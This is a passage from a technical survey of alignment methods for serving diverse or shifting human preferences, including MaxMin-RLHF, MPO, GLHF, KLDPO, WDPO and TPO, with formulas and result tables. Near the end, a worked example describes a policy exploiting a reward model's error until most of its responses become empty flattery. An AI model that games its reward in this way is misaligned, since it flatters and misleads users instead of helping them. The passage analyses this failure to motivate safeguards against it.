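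The larger test used Tulu2-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and GPT-4 in place of human raters. With 60 simulated training users from two groups, EM assigned every user to the right group after four rounds. A single reward model did badly when the groups were unequal. It predicted the minority's choices correctly 49% of the time when there were two majority users for every minority user, and 42% of the time, worse than chance, when there were ten. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that the trained policy won against the original Tulu2-7B, for three pairs of groups. The second group in each pair is the minority when the groups are unequal.

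| Training | Pair 1 | Pair 2 | Pair 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaxMin-RLHF | 57.5, 60.0 | 54.5, 56.0 | 57.8, 55.6 |
| One reward model, equal groups | 56.0, 52.0 | 53.7, 54.0 | 55.9, 52.6 |
| One reward model, ten to one | 55.1, 45.1 | 54.0, 46.0 | 56.0, 45.0 |

MaxMin-RLHF appears to have learned from equal groups, so the middle row is a fairer comparison than the last row, where the contrast is striking. In that fairer comparison, the worse-off group's win rate rose by 5.5, 0.8 and 2.9 points. The evaluation used 50 prompts, which gives each win rate a standard error of about 7 points.

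### When the minority is too small to learn from

The test with equal groups also does not show how MaxMin-RLHF performs when one group is small. The method fits the minority's reward model only to the minority's own comparisons, so it is least reliable for small groups, which need it most. *SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2025) repeated the film-review experiment with different group sizes and found that the minority had to make up about 20% of the data before its results came close to the majority's.

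Their remedy is to assume that the groups have some tastes in common. All the reward models share one layer, trained on everybody's comparisons, that represents general traits of a response. Each group has its own weights on those traits. If both groups dislike wrong answers, for example, the majority's comparisons help the minority's reward model detect them. The policy still maximises the reward of whichever group has the lowest.

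They tested this on film reviews and school mathematics problems. For the reviews, the majority wanted short ones and the minority wanted them mainly positive but also short. For the mathematics problems, both groups gave some credit for correct answers, but the majority mostly wanted brevity and the minority mostly wanted step-by-step explanations. The table gives the minority's average score.

| Minority share | Reviews, MaxMin-RLHF | Reviews, SharedRep-RLHF | Mathematics, MaxMin-RLHF | Mathematics, SharedRep-RLHF |
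|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 | 0.137 | 0.288 |
| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.194 | 0.293 |
| 15% | not reported | not reported | 0.317 | 0.277 |
| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.296 | 0.270 |

A maximin policy trained on the true rewards scored 0.808 on reviews and 0.415 on mathematics, so both methods left plenty of room for improvement. On mathematics, sharing helped when the minority's share was 10% or less. From 15% upwards, the minority had enough data of its own for separate reward models to do better. MaxMin-RLHF's score fell from 0.239 to 0.137 when the minority's share rose from 1% to 5%. More data about the minority shouldn't lower the score, so the results probably vary between training runs by much more than the stated error margins of about 0.003.

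### Rewards on different scales

Maximin compares one group's rewards with another's, but pairwise choices don't provide a common scale for doing so. The Bradley-Terry model uses only differences between rewards, so adding 1 to all of a group's rewards fits its choices equally well. If the minority's rewards in the example go up by 1, it values A at 1, B at 2 and C at 1.7. The lowest value across the two groups is then 1 for A, 0 for B and 0.7 for C, so maximin picks A, the minority's least favourite. If the majority's rewards go up by 1 instead, maximin picks B. In each case the group with the lower numbers determines the choice, even though neither group's preferences have changed.

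This also limits a result by Mukherjee and colleagues, who state that the worst-off group is the one whose own best policy is the most random, meaning that its rewards distinguish least between responses. Adding a constant to one group's rewards doesn't change its best policy but can change which group is worst off, so the statement can hold only for rewards that are already on a common scale.

Wang, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *MPO*, remove the arbitrary constant by normalising each reward:

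$$\tilde r_k(x,y)=r_k(x,y)-\beta\log\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\!\left[e^{r_k(x,y')/\beta}\right]$$

The subtracted term is the best value that a policy trained only for group $k$ could achieve on that prompt, after the KL penalty. As with excess loss, subtracting it measures how far each group falls short of its own best result. If $\pi_k$ is the policy trained for group $k$ alone, the normalised reward equals $\beta\log(\pi_k/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$. With this reward, the maximin objective minimises the largest KL divergence between the shared policy and any group's own policy.

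The solution needs no further reinforcement learning. It multiplies the groups' policies together, each raised to a power:

$$\pi^\star(y\mid x)\ \propto\ \prod_{k}\pi_k(y\mid x)^{\lambda_k}$$

The powers $\lambda_k$ add up to 1, and a short optimisation finds them. In the example with A, B and C, suppose the reference model writes all three equally often and $\beta=0.1$. The majority's own policy writes A 95% of the time, C 5% of the time, and B almost never. The minority's policy is the same with A and B swapped. Choosing one of the two policies at random would produce C only 5% of the time. Multiplying the two policies with equal powers produces C 79% of the time, because C is the only response with a non-negligible probability under both. The average value to each group is then 0.66, compared with 0.51 for the random choice.

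Wang and colleagues tested this on Qwen 2.5-7B, using three goals (helpfulness, harmlessness and humour) in place of groups of people. The table gives each policy's win rate against the reference model on the goal where it did worst.

| Method | $\beta=0.1$ | $\beta=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|
| Reward Soups (averages the models' parameters) | 44.8% | 50.0% |
| MaxMin-RLHF | 44.6% | 46.1% |
| MPO | 46.3% | 53.1% |

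MPO had the best result in both settings, but at $\beta=0.1$ it still lost more often than it won on its worst goal. At $\beta=0.5$, a model trained only to be helpful had a worst-case win rate of 47.6%, higher than MaxMin-RLHF's. MPO takes less time to train but keeps one model per goal in memory, and each comparison must be labelled with the preference it expresses.

In *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment*, Wang, Peters and colleagues (2026) make a related correction within reinforcement learning. Group relative policy optimisation, a common training algorithm, generates several responses to the same prompt and compares each one's reward with the others'. Their version instead compares each response's reward with past rewards from users with the same kind of preference. This is meant to keep the most common preferences from outweighing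 the rest. They report faster learning and higher rewards than with the standard algorithm. They aim to learn each group's preferences rather than maximise the lowest reward.

### How much say an extreme group should have

Removing constants doesn't make the groups' reward units comparable. In the Bradley-Terry model, a reward gap of 1 means that people pick the better response 73% of the time, and a gap of 10 means that they almost always do. So a group whose members answer very consistently looks as if it cares more. Suppose the minority's gaps are ten times as large as before. Measured from each group's favourite, the minority now loses 10 under A and 3 under C, while the majority loses 1 under B. Minimising the largest loss therefore selects B, which is the favourite of a tenth of the population and the response the rest like least. A developer could divide each group's rewards by their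 standard deviation, but that would erase the difference between a group with a mild preference and one with a great deal at stake.

Groups could also exploit this deliberately by always voting for whatever moves the policy their way. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) studies raters who misreport their preferences, though the goal there is total welfare instead of maximin. It finds that, without further assumptions, any method that removes the incentive to misreport must fall short of the best policy by a constant amount.

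The simplest reply to the objection that maximin gives small or extreme groups too much power is to use less of it. Ramesh and colleagues propose a mixture of the two objectives, with a setting $\chi$ between 0 and 1:

$$(1-\chi)\sum_g\mu_g\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\pi,D_g)+\chi\,\max_g\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\pi,D_g)$$

The weights $\mu_g$ can be the groups' shares of the population. In the original example, A then scores $0.9(1-\chi)$ and C scores 0.7, so A wins when $\chi$ is below 0.22 and C wins when it is above. This is the same as capping the minority's weight at a chosen level, with the switch from A to C at a cap of 30%. If the developer weights the two groups equally, A scores at most 0.5 and C wins at every $\chi$. The choice of $\mu$ can therefore matter more than the choice of $\chi$. Ramesh and colleagues leave the tuning to future work.

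*Projection Optimization* (2025) uses a family of rules between averaging and maximin, indexed by a number $p$, which approach maximin as $p$ goes to minus infinity. The familiar example is the power mean, which raises each group's value to the power $p$, averages the results and takes the $p$-th root. At $p=1$ it is the ordinary average. In the example, A wins for $p$ above about 0.3 and C wins below that, so a developer who wants C can use a rule that is still far from maximin.

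None of these settings helps if a group wants something that the model shouldn't provide to anyone. Maximin takes preferences as given, so a group that rated every civil answer at zero would have the lowest reward until the model became uncivil. *Position* (2026) describes a proposal to replace preference matching with standards that all affected parties negotiate, and notes that the leading frameworks for serving diverse values already accept the need for constraints. In practice, the developer would rule out unacceptable responses first and apply maximin only to the rest. This order is sensible, but the hardest disagreement would then be about which constraints to choose, and maximin can't help resolve it.

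### Who draws the groups

Maximin also depends on how the developer groups people. Suppose the developer groups them by age, and 10% of every age group prefers B, so no group represents that minority. Each age group then values A at 0.9 on average and C at 0.7, so maximin over age groups picks A, as averaging does.

EM partly answers this objection because it groups people by their choices, but the developer still has to choose the number of groups, and each person can belong to only one. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) allows overlapping groups, so one person can count as a woman, a parent and a coffee expert. The developer must still list the groups in advance and know which ones each user belongs to.

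Their method, GLHF, also replaces the maximin goal. Suppose the best achievable welfare is 0.4 for one group and 0.9 for another. Under maximin, a policy that gives both groups 0.4 is optimal, because the first group can't do better. GLHF instead compares each group's welfare with what the best fixed mix of responses for that group would achieve, so its target for the second group is close to 0.9. The algorithm keeps a mix of responses for each group, combines the mixes of all the groups a user belongs to, and updates them after each comparison. The error bound for a group depends on its expected number of members in the data, so a group a tenth the size of another needs about ten times as many comparisons in total for the same bound.

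Comparisons may not show how strongly people feel, which limits what any such method can guarantee. Suppose the minority in the example makes up 40% of people, and everyone always picks the response they value more. Then 60% of people pick A over C, even though C has the higher average value, at 0.7 against 0.6. The comparisons would be the same if C were worth only 0.1 to everyone, but A would then be the better choice.

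Brodkey and colleagues measure the loss as distortion, the welfare of the best fixed mix divided by the welfare the policy achieves. If people choose according to a Bradley-Terry model in which $\kappa$ sets how reliably they pick the better response, GLHF's distortion in every group approaches at most

$$\frac{\kappa}{2}\cdot\frac{e^{\kappa}+1}{e^{\kappa}-1}$$

as the data grow. This is 1.08 at $\kappa=1$, where people pick a response worth 1 over one worth 0 about 73% of the time, and 2.07 at $\kappa=4$, where they do so 98% of the time. More reliable choices make the guarantee worse because occasional "wrong" choices are what reveals that a preference is weak. No method can improve on this bound in the worst case, but it falls towards 1 for groups whose members share a favourite.

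The tests of GLHF used one simulated comparison from each person. Some comparisons were based on real ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people, and others on ratings of six answers to a science question by a language model playing different personas. The table gives the average distortion in the worst group. Nash learning from human feedback looks for one mix of responses for everybody that no other mix beats in pairwise comparisons.

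| Method | Coffees | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| GLHF | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| Nash learning, one mix for everybody | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| Random choice, no training | 1.12 | 1.74 |

In the coffee test, training on the whole population left the worst group worse off than a random choice, and GLHF did only slightly better than the random choice. The researchers chose the coffee groups by judgement after looking at some of the ratings, so groups picked without that knowledge might benefit less. Both tests used a single question with a short, fixed list of responses, which is far simpler than training a language model to write its own responses.

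## Guarding alignment against shifted prompts and preferences

A language model can disappoint its users even when they all agree, because their prompts may differ from those in the training data or their preferences may have changed since the developer collected the comparisons. Several methods therefore put an uncertainty set around the preference data, and most of them need no group labels.

### What can change in a preference dataset

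Each comparison consists of a prompt $x$, two responses $y_1$ and $y_2$, and a label $s$ that records which response the person chose. Within a group $g$, the probability of a comparison is

$$P_g(x,y_1,y_2,s)=P_g(x)\;P_g(y_1,y_2\mid x)\;P_g(s\mid x,y_1,y_2)$$

A prompt shift changes the first factor, as when a model tuned on general conversation starts work in a hospital. The middle factor changes when a different model writes the responses, which happens during training itself. A preference shift changes the last factor, as when people see the same two responses but now choose the shorter. A shift in the group mix changes only how much each group counts and none of the three factors.

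Reweighting can help with a prompt shift if the data contain some prompts of the new kind. It helps less with a preference shift. If every recorded choice favours the longer response, no reweighting will produce a comparison that favours the shorter one.

### KLDPO: exponential weights

Xu, Vemuri and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, put a single ball around the joint distribution of prompts, responses and labels. They call the version with a KL ball KLDPO. With $n$ comparisons and a price $\tau$ on each unit of divergence, the adversary chooses weights $w_i$ that add up to 1 and maximise

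$$\sum_i w_i\,\ell_i-\tau\sum_i w_i\log(n\,w_i)$$

where $\ell_i$ is the DPO loss on pair $i$. Setting the derivative to zero shows that $\log w_i$ equals $\ell_i/\tau$ plus a constant, so

$$w_i=\frac{e^{\ell_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{\ell_j/\tau}}$$

At each step, the algorithm computes the losses in a batch, turns them into weights and takes a gradient step on the weighted loss. When the batch is spread over several processors, the algorithm collects the losses from all of them before computing the weights, because weights based on only a few pairs would be very noisy.

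The developer sets $\tau$ directly, and smaller values mean more robustness. Xu and colleagues used values from 0.1 down to 0.005, which are more extreme than they look. A pair that the policy has learned nothing about has a loss of 0.693. Suppose training has multiplied the odds of the preferred response in another pair by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, which is a modest change for a response of several hundred words. With $\beta=0.01$, the value in their larger experiments, that pair has a loss of 0.644. At $\tau=0.005$, the first pair gets about 17,000 times the weight of the second. At this setting, KLDPO trains almost entirely on the pairs in each batch that the policy has learned least.

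### Dr. DPO and the opposite sign

A high loss can mean that a pair reflects an unusual preference or that someone clicked the wrong button. Wu and colleagues also describe their method, Dr. DPO, as distributionally robust, but they built it for noisy labels. Its loss differs from the KLDPO loss by two minus signs:

$$\text{KLDPO: }\ \tau\log\frac1n\sum_i e^{\ell_i/\tau}\qquad\quad\text{Dr. DPO: }\ -\tau\log\frac1n\sum_i e^{-\ell_i/\tau}$$

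The gradients of KLDPO and Dr. DPO are both weighted sums of the gradients for individual pairs. The weights are proportional to $e^{\ell_i/\tau}$ in KLDPO and to $e^{-\ell_i/\tau}$ in Dr. DPO, so Dr. DPO gives less weight to pairs with high losses. In effect, Dr. DPO trains on the most favourable distribution near the data. Blanchet and colleagues associate this kind of correction with robust statistics.

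KLDPO and Dr. DPO give very different odds for the population from the previous section, where 90% of people always pick A and 10% always pick B. Setting the derivative of each robust loss to zero gives A-to-B odds of $9^{\tau/(\tau+1)}$ for KLDPO and, when $\tau$ is above 1, $9^{\tau/(\tau-1)}$ for Dr. DPO.

| $\tau$ | Fitted chance that A wins, KLDPO | Fitted chance that A wins, Dr. DPO |
|---|---|---|
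| Infinite (DPO) | 90% | 90% |
| 4 | 85% | 95% |
| 2 | 81% | 99% |
| 1 | 75% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 55% | 100% |

If the choices of B are slips by people who prefer A, Dr. DPO recovers their true preference at $\tau=1$ and KLDPO moves away from it. If they come from a minority with different tastes, Dr. DPO erases that minority's preferences. The losses are the same in both cases, so the developer cannot work out which method to use by tuning $\tau$. Asking the same people to judge the high-loss pairs again would be more informative, because most slips should disappear the second time, leaving the real preferences.

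KLDPO also helps the minority less than it appears to in the table. In the earlier example with $\beta=0.1$, DPO's odds for A are 3.5 billion to one. KLDPO reduces them to 59,049 to one at $\tau=1$, which makes no practical difference, and to about 7 to one at $\tau=0.1$, but it never favours B.

### WDPO: a penalty on sensitivity

The second method that Xu and colleagues propose, WDPO, uses a Wasserstein ball. If the adversary moves example $z_i$ by a small step $\delta_i$, the loss rises by about $\nabla_z\ell(\theta;z_i)\cdot\delta_i$. With exponent $p=2$, the average squared length of the steps can be at most $\rho^2$. The best use of this allowance is to move every example in the direction of its own gradient, and further where the gradient is longer. The worst-case risk is then approximately

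$$\frac1n\sum_i\ell(\theta;z_i)+\rho\sqrt{\frac1n\sum_i\big\|\nabla_z\ell(\theta;z_i)\big\|^2}$$

This is the ordinary DPO loss plus a penalty on how sharply the loss changes when the input does.

The practical version differs considerably from the Wasserstein ball in the theory. The result that justifies the formula assumes a radius that shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$, which, as discussed earlier, suits sampling error better than a lasting shift. Words are also discrete, so the algorithm takes gradients with respect to the numerical vectors (embeddings) that represent them. These gradients describe slight changes in wording, not a switch from choosing A to choosing B, so the penalty gives no direct protection against a preference shift, which is the problem the paper aims to solve.

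Averaging over the few examples on each processor made the penalty noisy, so Xu and colleagues took another shortcut and replaced the square root with the squared gradient length itself. They justify this with the inequality $\sqrt x<x$, which holds only when $x$ is above 1. DPO gradients contain the factor $\beta$, so at $\beta=0.01$ their squared length may well be below 1, and the penalty would then be weaker than the theory requires.

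### How much data the guarantees require

Xu and colleagues prove that, as the number of comparisons $n$ grows, the fitted parameters approach the best robust parameters at a rate of $n^{-1/4}$ for both methods. At this rate, halving the error takes 16 times as much data, compared with 4 times for DPO. The result assumes that the logarithm of each response's probability is linear in known features, apart from a normalising term. It also assumes that the comparisons cover every direction of the feature space under every distribution in the ball, which rules out a ball large enough for the adversary to put all its weight on one pair.

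The proof appears to have a gap. It takes a bound that holds for one fixed set of parameters and applies it to the fitted parameters, which depend on the data. The later proof in *TPO* bounds the error for all parameter values at once, and the resulting bound grows with the number of parameters.

The slow rate may come from the proof technique rather than from robustness itself. Sahu and Wells (2026) report in *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* that a different proof technique gives a rate of $n^{-1/2}$ for KLDPO and WDPO as well as for their own method. None of these results shows how well the robust parameters perform after a particular shift.

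### Tests of KLDPO and WDPO

In their first experiment, Xu and colleagues trained GPT-2 on short social-media texts. A classifier scored how much anger and fear each text expressed, and a mixture of the two scores determined which of two completions was preferred. The training mixture mostly rewarded fear. As the test mixture moved towards anger, DPO's score fell sharply, while both robust methods stayed stable. DPO did best when the test mixture was close to the training mixture.

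The second experiment used Llama-3.2-1B, trained with preferences from ArmoRM, a reward model that scores responses on 19 separate qualities. Each model learned from an equal mixture of two qualities, and ArmoRM then scored it on four individual qualities and overall. KLDPO and WDPO beat DPO on all five measures. They beat it on correctness and helpfulness even when trained on those two qualities, where guarding against a shift should bring no benefit. Better regularisation therefore explains at least part of the improvement.

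The third experiment had no designed shift. It evaluated models trained on ArmoRM's overall preferences using the Open LLM Leaderboard, a set of standard tests. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B and, from *TPO*, the result for ordinary DPO on the same base model.

| Test | DPO | KLDPO, $\tau=0.005$ | KLDPO, $\tau=0.01$ | DPO in *TPO* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 62% | 72% | 75% | 75.4% |
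| Hard mathematics (MATH) | 3% | 24% | 22% | 19.5% |
| Reasoning about stories (MuSR) | 44% | 34% | 36% | 38.0% |
| Exam questions (MMLU-Pro) | 33% | 37% | 37% | 36.8% |

KLDPO's gain over DPO in mathematics is large mainly because DPO did so badly. After DPO, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 3%, while a model with 1 billion parameters scored 8%. The DPO run had probably damaged the larger model. In the last column, ordinary DPO comes close to KLDPO's results, though with different prompts, one pass through the data instead of two, and $\beta=0.1$ instead of 0.01. KLDPO most likely avoided damage that a developer can also avoid by changing the DPO settings. KLDPO also lost 8 to 10 points on reasoning about stories.

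WDPO is missing from the table because it needs two gradients at each step, which took too much compute at this model size. On a 3-billion-parameter model, WDPO raised the instruction-following score from 55% to 62%, and KLDPO raised it to 74%.

### Robust reward models and regression

Developers who use a separate reward model can make that model robust instead. Mandal and colleagues did this in 2025, and also developed robust versions of DPO and of the policy training that follows reward modelling. According to Xu and colleagues, Mandal's group used total variation balls and gave guarantees on how well the algorithm minimises the loss, not on how accurately it estimates the parameters. A total variation ball lets the adversary put a large share of the weight on a single example, as an earlier section showed, so one wrong label could mislead the reward model.

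Bukharin and colleagues' method, R3M, takes the opposite approach, as does Dr. DPO. Sahu and Wells write that R3M treats corrupted labels as rare outliers, which the reward model estimates alongside the rewards. Both approaches are called robust reward modelling, so a developer has to check which one a given method uses.

The method that Sahu and Wells propose, DRO-REBEL, replaces the logistic loss with ordinary regression. In each round, the current policy $\pi_t$ writes two responses to a prompt, and a reward function $r$ scores them. The new policy then minimises

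$$\left(\frac1\eta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_t(y_1\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_2\mid x)}{\pi_t(y_2\mid x)}\right]-\big[r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big]\right)^2$$

where $\eta$ controls the size of the change. If the first response scores 2 points higher and $\eta$ is 0.5, for example, the policy should multiply the odds in its favour by $e$, or about 2.7. The robust version minimises the worst case of this squared error over a Wasserstein, KL or chi-squared ball. The first leads to a gradient penalty and the second to importance weights. The third requires a search over a single number at each update.

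Regression makes the theory simpler because the squared loss has the same curvature everywhere. The curvature of the logistic loss is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the predicted chance of the recorded choice. It falls from 0.25 at $p=50\%$ to about 0.01 at $p=99\%$, and the bounds for KLDPO and WDPO get worse as it falls. Sahu and Wells report that DRO-REBEL outperformed earlier robust and ordinary methods on the emotion texts, on ArmoRM mixtures and on a dataset of helpful and harmless responses. But the method uses the reward function's scores as ground truth, so guarding against a different mix of pairs won't correct a wrong score.

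### TPO: separate radii for three shifts

*TPO* gives shifts in prompts and shifts in preferences separate radii, so the developer can specify that prompts may change a great deal but preferences only a little. The developer can't do this with a single ball around the joint distribution.

For preferences, the adversary may reverse each recorded choice with a probability of up to $\rho^S$. Let $m$ be the DPO margin, which is positive when the policy favours the recorded winner. The loss is $\log(1+e^{-m})$, and reversing the label raises it by exactly $m$, so the worst case is

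$$\log(1+e^{-m})+\rho^S\max(m,0)$$

DPO can always lower its loss by increasing the margin. Here the margin stops growing at $\log\frac{1-\rho^S}{\rho^S}$, which is 4.6 when $\rho^S$ is 1% and 2.2 when it is 10%. A margin of 2.2 also fits a population where one person in ten disagrees. A radius of 50% or more makes the best margin zero, so the policy learns nothing. Unlike KLDPO's weights, this set includes preferences that nobody in the data expressed. But it allows the same amount of disagreement about every pair in a group, even pairs on which people are unanimous.

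The algorithm shifts each prompt's embedding in the direction that raises the loss, without changing the responses. It also updates the group weights as GR-DPO does, but limits how far they can move from the training proportions. At a radius of 0.2, for example, a group with 3% of the data can have a weight of at most 23%.

The adversary chooses all three shifts independently, so the objective covers the case where the worst prompts, the worst disagreements and the worst group mix occur together. The guarantee has a rate of $n_{\min}^{-1/4}$, where $n_{\min}$ is the number of comparisons in the smallest group. If that group has 300 of 10,000 comparisons, collecting more data from the other groups does not improve the stated bound. The proof also contains a finer version in which each group's error counts only as much as its largest permitted weight. That version would favour TPO when the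 group radius is small.

### What the TPO experiments show

The main test used the emotion texts again, with the first four tokens of each text as the prompt. The researchers sampled eight completions per prompt and used the best and the worst as a pair, according to a score that was 80% fear and 20% anger. They then created the shifts as follows:

- Group mix: a clustering algorithm sorted the examples into six groups, which made up between 3% and 40% of the training data and equal shares of the test data.
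- Prompts: a synonym replaced at most one word per prompt, from a list of six words such as "happy" and "afraid".
- Preferences: the score changed to 80% anger and 20% fear.

The table gives worst-group accuracy for Qwen2.5-0.5B, averaged over three training runs. A model is correct when it favours the response with the higher score.

| Method | No shift | Group mix | Prompts | Preferences | All three |
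|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 77.8% | 76.2% | 77.0% | 78.2% | 76.4% |
| Dr. DPO | 81.4% | 77.1% | 76.8% | 75.9% | 75.2% |
| WDPO | 84.1% | 78.9% | 82.2% | 81.5% | 78.8% |
| TPO, group part only | 77.3% | 76.8% | 78.3% | 79.2% | 76.1% |
| TPO, prompt part only | 83.8% | 80.4% | 81.1% | 83.0% | 79.7% |
| TPO, preference part only | 78.3% | 78.0% | 79.8% | 80.0% | 76.1% |
| TPO, all parts | 85.1% | 81.7% | 82.6% | 82.3% | 79.9% |

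The full method did best in four of the five columns. However, the prompt part alone helped more than the group part when the group mix changed, and more than the preference part when preferences changed, even though those parts are meant to guard against those shifts. The full method's largest gain over DPO, 7.3 points, came when there was no shift. Shifting the embeddings seems to act mainly as a regulariser, which would also explain why WDPO did well here.

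Even that benefit depends on the base model. Averaged over the four shifted test sets, TPO improved worst-group accuracy by 0.5 points with Llama-3.2-1B and by 3.3 to 4.7 points with the three other models tested, which had at most 3 billion parameters. With Llama-3.2-1B and all three shifts, WDPO's worst-group accuracy was 81.2%, below DPO's 82.6%, and TPO reached only 83.2%. With Qwen and all three shifts, the full method beat the prompt part alone by 0.3 points, but its standard deviation between runs was 1.8 points.

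The shifts in the score were mild. With Qwen2.5-0.5B, DPO's average accuracy fell only from 86.9% to 82.9% when the score changed from mostly fear to mostly anger, so the two scores must agree on most test pairs. But the group mix changed by a total variation distance of 0.32, more than the method allowed for, since the largest group radius the researchers tried was 0.2. They chose the settings by average accuracy on unshifted validation data, which keeps the comparison fair but tends to favour settings with little robustness.

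In a separate test, the researchers reversed the labels of 10% to 40% of the training pairs and left the test data clean. When they chose the pairs at random, rDPO did best. It assumes a known rate of random errors and corrects for it. When they instead reversed the pairs with the largest score differences, Dr. DPO did well at low rates and TPO did best at high ones, perhaps because Dr. DPO can detect errors by their high losses only while most similar pairs are labelled correctly. TPO limits how confident the policy becomes about any pair and does not rely on detecting errors.

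Dr. DPO ranked last among the seven methods on the shifted emotion data with both base models, as expected from its sign. A direct test would compare Dr. DPO with KLDPO on data that contain both wrong labels and a real minority, but neither Xu and colleagues nor *TPO* did this.

Training Llama-3.2-1B with all three parts of TPO took about 15 minutes longer than DPO on two processors, and the prompt part accounted for about 10 of those minutes.

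### When the policy causes the shift

All these methods guard against changes in the world. During RLHF, the policy also changes the distribution of responses. The reward model learns from responses that an earlier model wrote. If the reward model overrates some kind of response, training will push the policy to produce more of it.

Suppose that the reference model produces empty flattery once in 1,000 responses, and that the reward model mistakenly scores it 2 points higher than all other responses, which score equally. This error hardly affects the reward model's average loss because flattery is so rare. But the best policy under the usual KL penalty multiplies the probability of flattery by $e^{2/\beta}$ before rescaling. With $\beta=0.5$, flattery rises from 0.1% to 5% of responses. With $\beta=0.1$, the factor is 485 million and almost every response is flattery.

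DRO on the comparisons gives only partial protection. If the data include comparisons in which people rejected flattery, the adversary will give them more weight because their loss is high. If the data contain none, an f-divergence ball limited to the observed examples can't include the distribution that the policy is moving towards. Sahu and Wells use "overoptimisation" as another name for distribution shift, but the two are worth distinguishing because a developer can't control how users' tastes change but can decide how far to let the policy move.

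One option is to penalise departures from the reference model more strongly. Huang and colleagues' $\chi$PO adds a chi-squared penalty, which rises much faster than KL when a rare response becomes common. In the flattery example, replacing KL with the (unhalved) chi-squared divergence at $\beta=0.1$ limits flattery to about 1.1% of responses. However, the penalty also keeps good responses rare if the reference model rarely writes them.

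Another option is to collect new comparisons of the current policy's responses. If there is no budget for that, the developer can reweight the old comparisons by how much more often the current policy would write those responses than the old policy did. But if the current policy mostly writes flattery and only 10 of the 10,000 old comparisons involve it, the corrected reward model will depend almost entirely on those 10.

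### Worst groups in reasoning tasks

In reinforcement learning for mathematics or code, a program usually checks each answer, so changing preferences matter less. The groups could be difficulty levels. Suppose a model succeeds in 90% of attempts at easy problems, 50% at medium ones and none at the hardest. Group DRO on the raw error rate would shift the weight to the hardest problems.

Group relative policy optimisation, however, gets no training signal from a problem when all the responses to it receive the same score. With eight responses per problem, both right and wrong answers appear for 57% of the easy problems, 99% of the medium ones and none of the hardest. The adversary would therefore shift training towards the hardest problems, which provide no signal. This is an extreme case of the weakness of weighting by raw loss, and the remedy is again to weight groups by how much they can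 still improve.

### How the tests compare

The table sets out the main tests of KLDPO, WDPO and TPO against ordinary DPO.

| Test | Largest model | Shift | Judge | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KLDPO and WDPO, emotion texts | GPT-2 | From fear to anger | Emotion classifier | Stable scores where DPO's fell |
| KLDPO and WDPO, ArmoRM qualities | 1 billion parameters | From two qualities to others | ArmoRM, which also chose the training labels | Better on all five measures |
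| TPO, emotion texts | 3 billion | Group mix, synonyms, fear to anger | Emotion classifier | Worst-group accuracy up 0.5 to 4.7 points |
| KLDPO, leaderboard | 8 billion | None designed | Answer keys and programs | Instruction following up 10 to 13 points, story reasoning down 8 to 10 |
| TPO, leaderboard | 8 billion | None designed | Answer keys and programs | Instruction following up 2 to 4 points |

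The gains are smallest where the DPO baseline is strongest. On the leaderboard with Llama-3.2-1B, *TPO* reports average scores of 28.3% for DPO, 28.0% for WDPO, 28.8% for TPO and 29.0% for Dr. DPO. These differences are too small to show that any method is better.

All of these tests used preferences from reward models, so they don't show how well the methods work when real people's preferences change. A more convincing test would train a model on comparisons from one year or country and have people in another judge its responses.

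The papers also give no evidence of use in products. Xu and colleagues' paper has two co-authors at Google DeepMind and one at Tencent's AI laboratory, but it doesn't describe a deployed model trained with KLDPO or WDPO. *TPO* states that its work involves no deployment.
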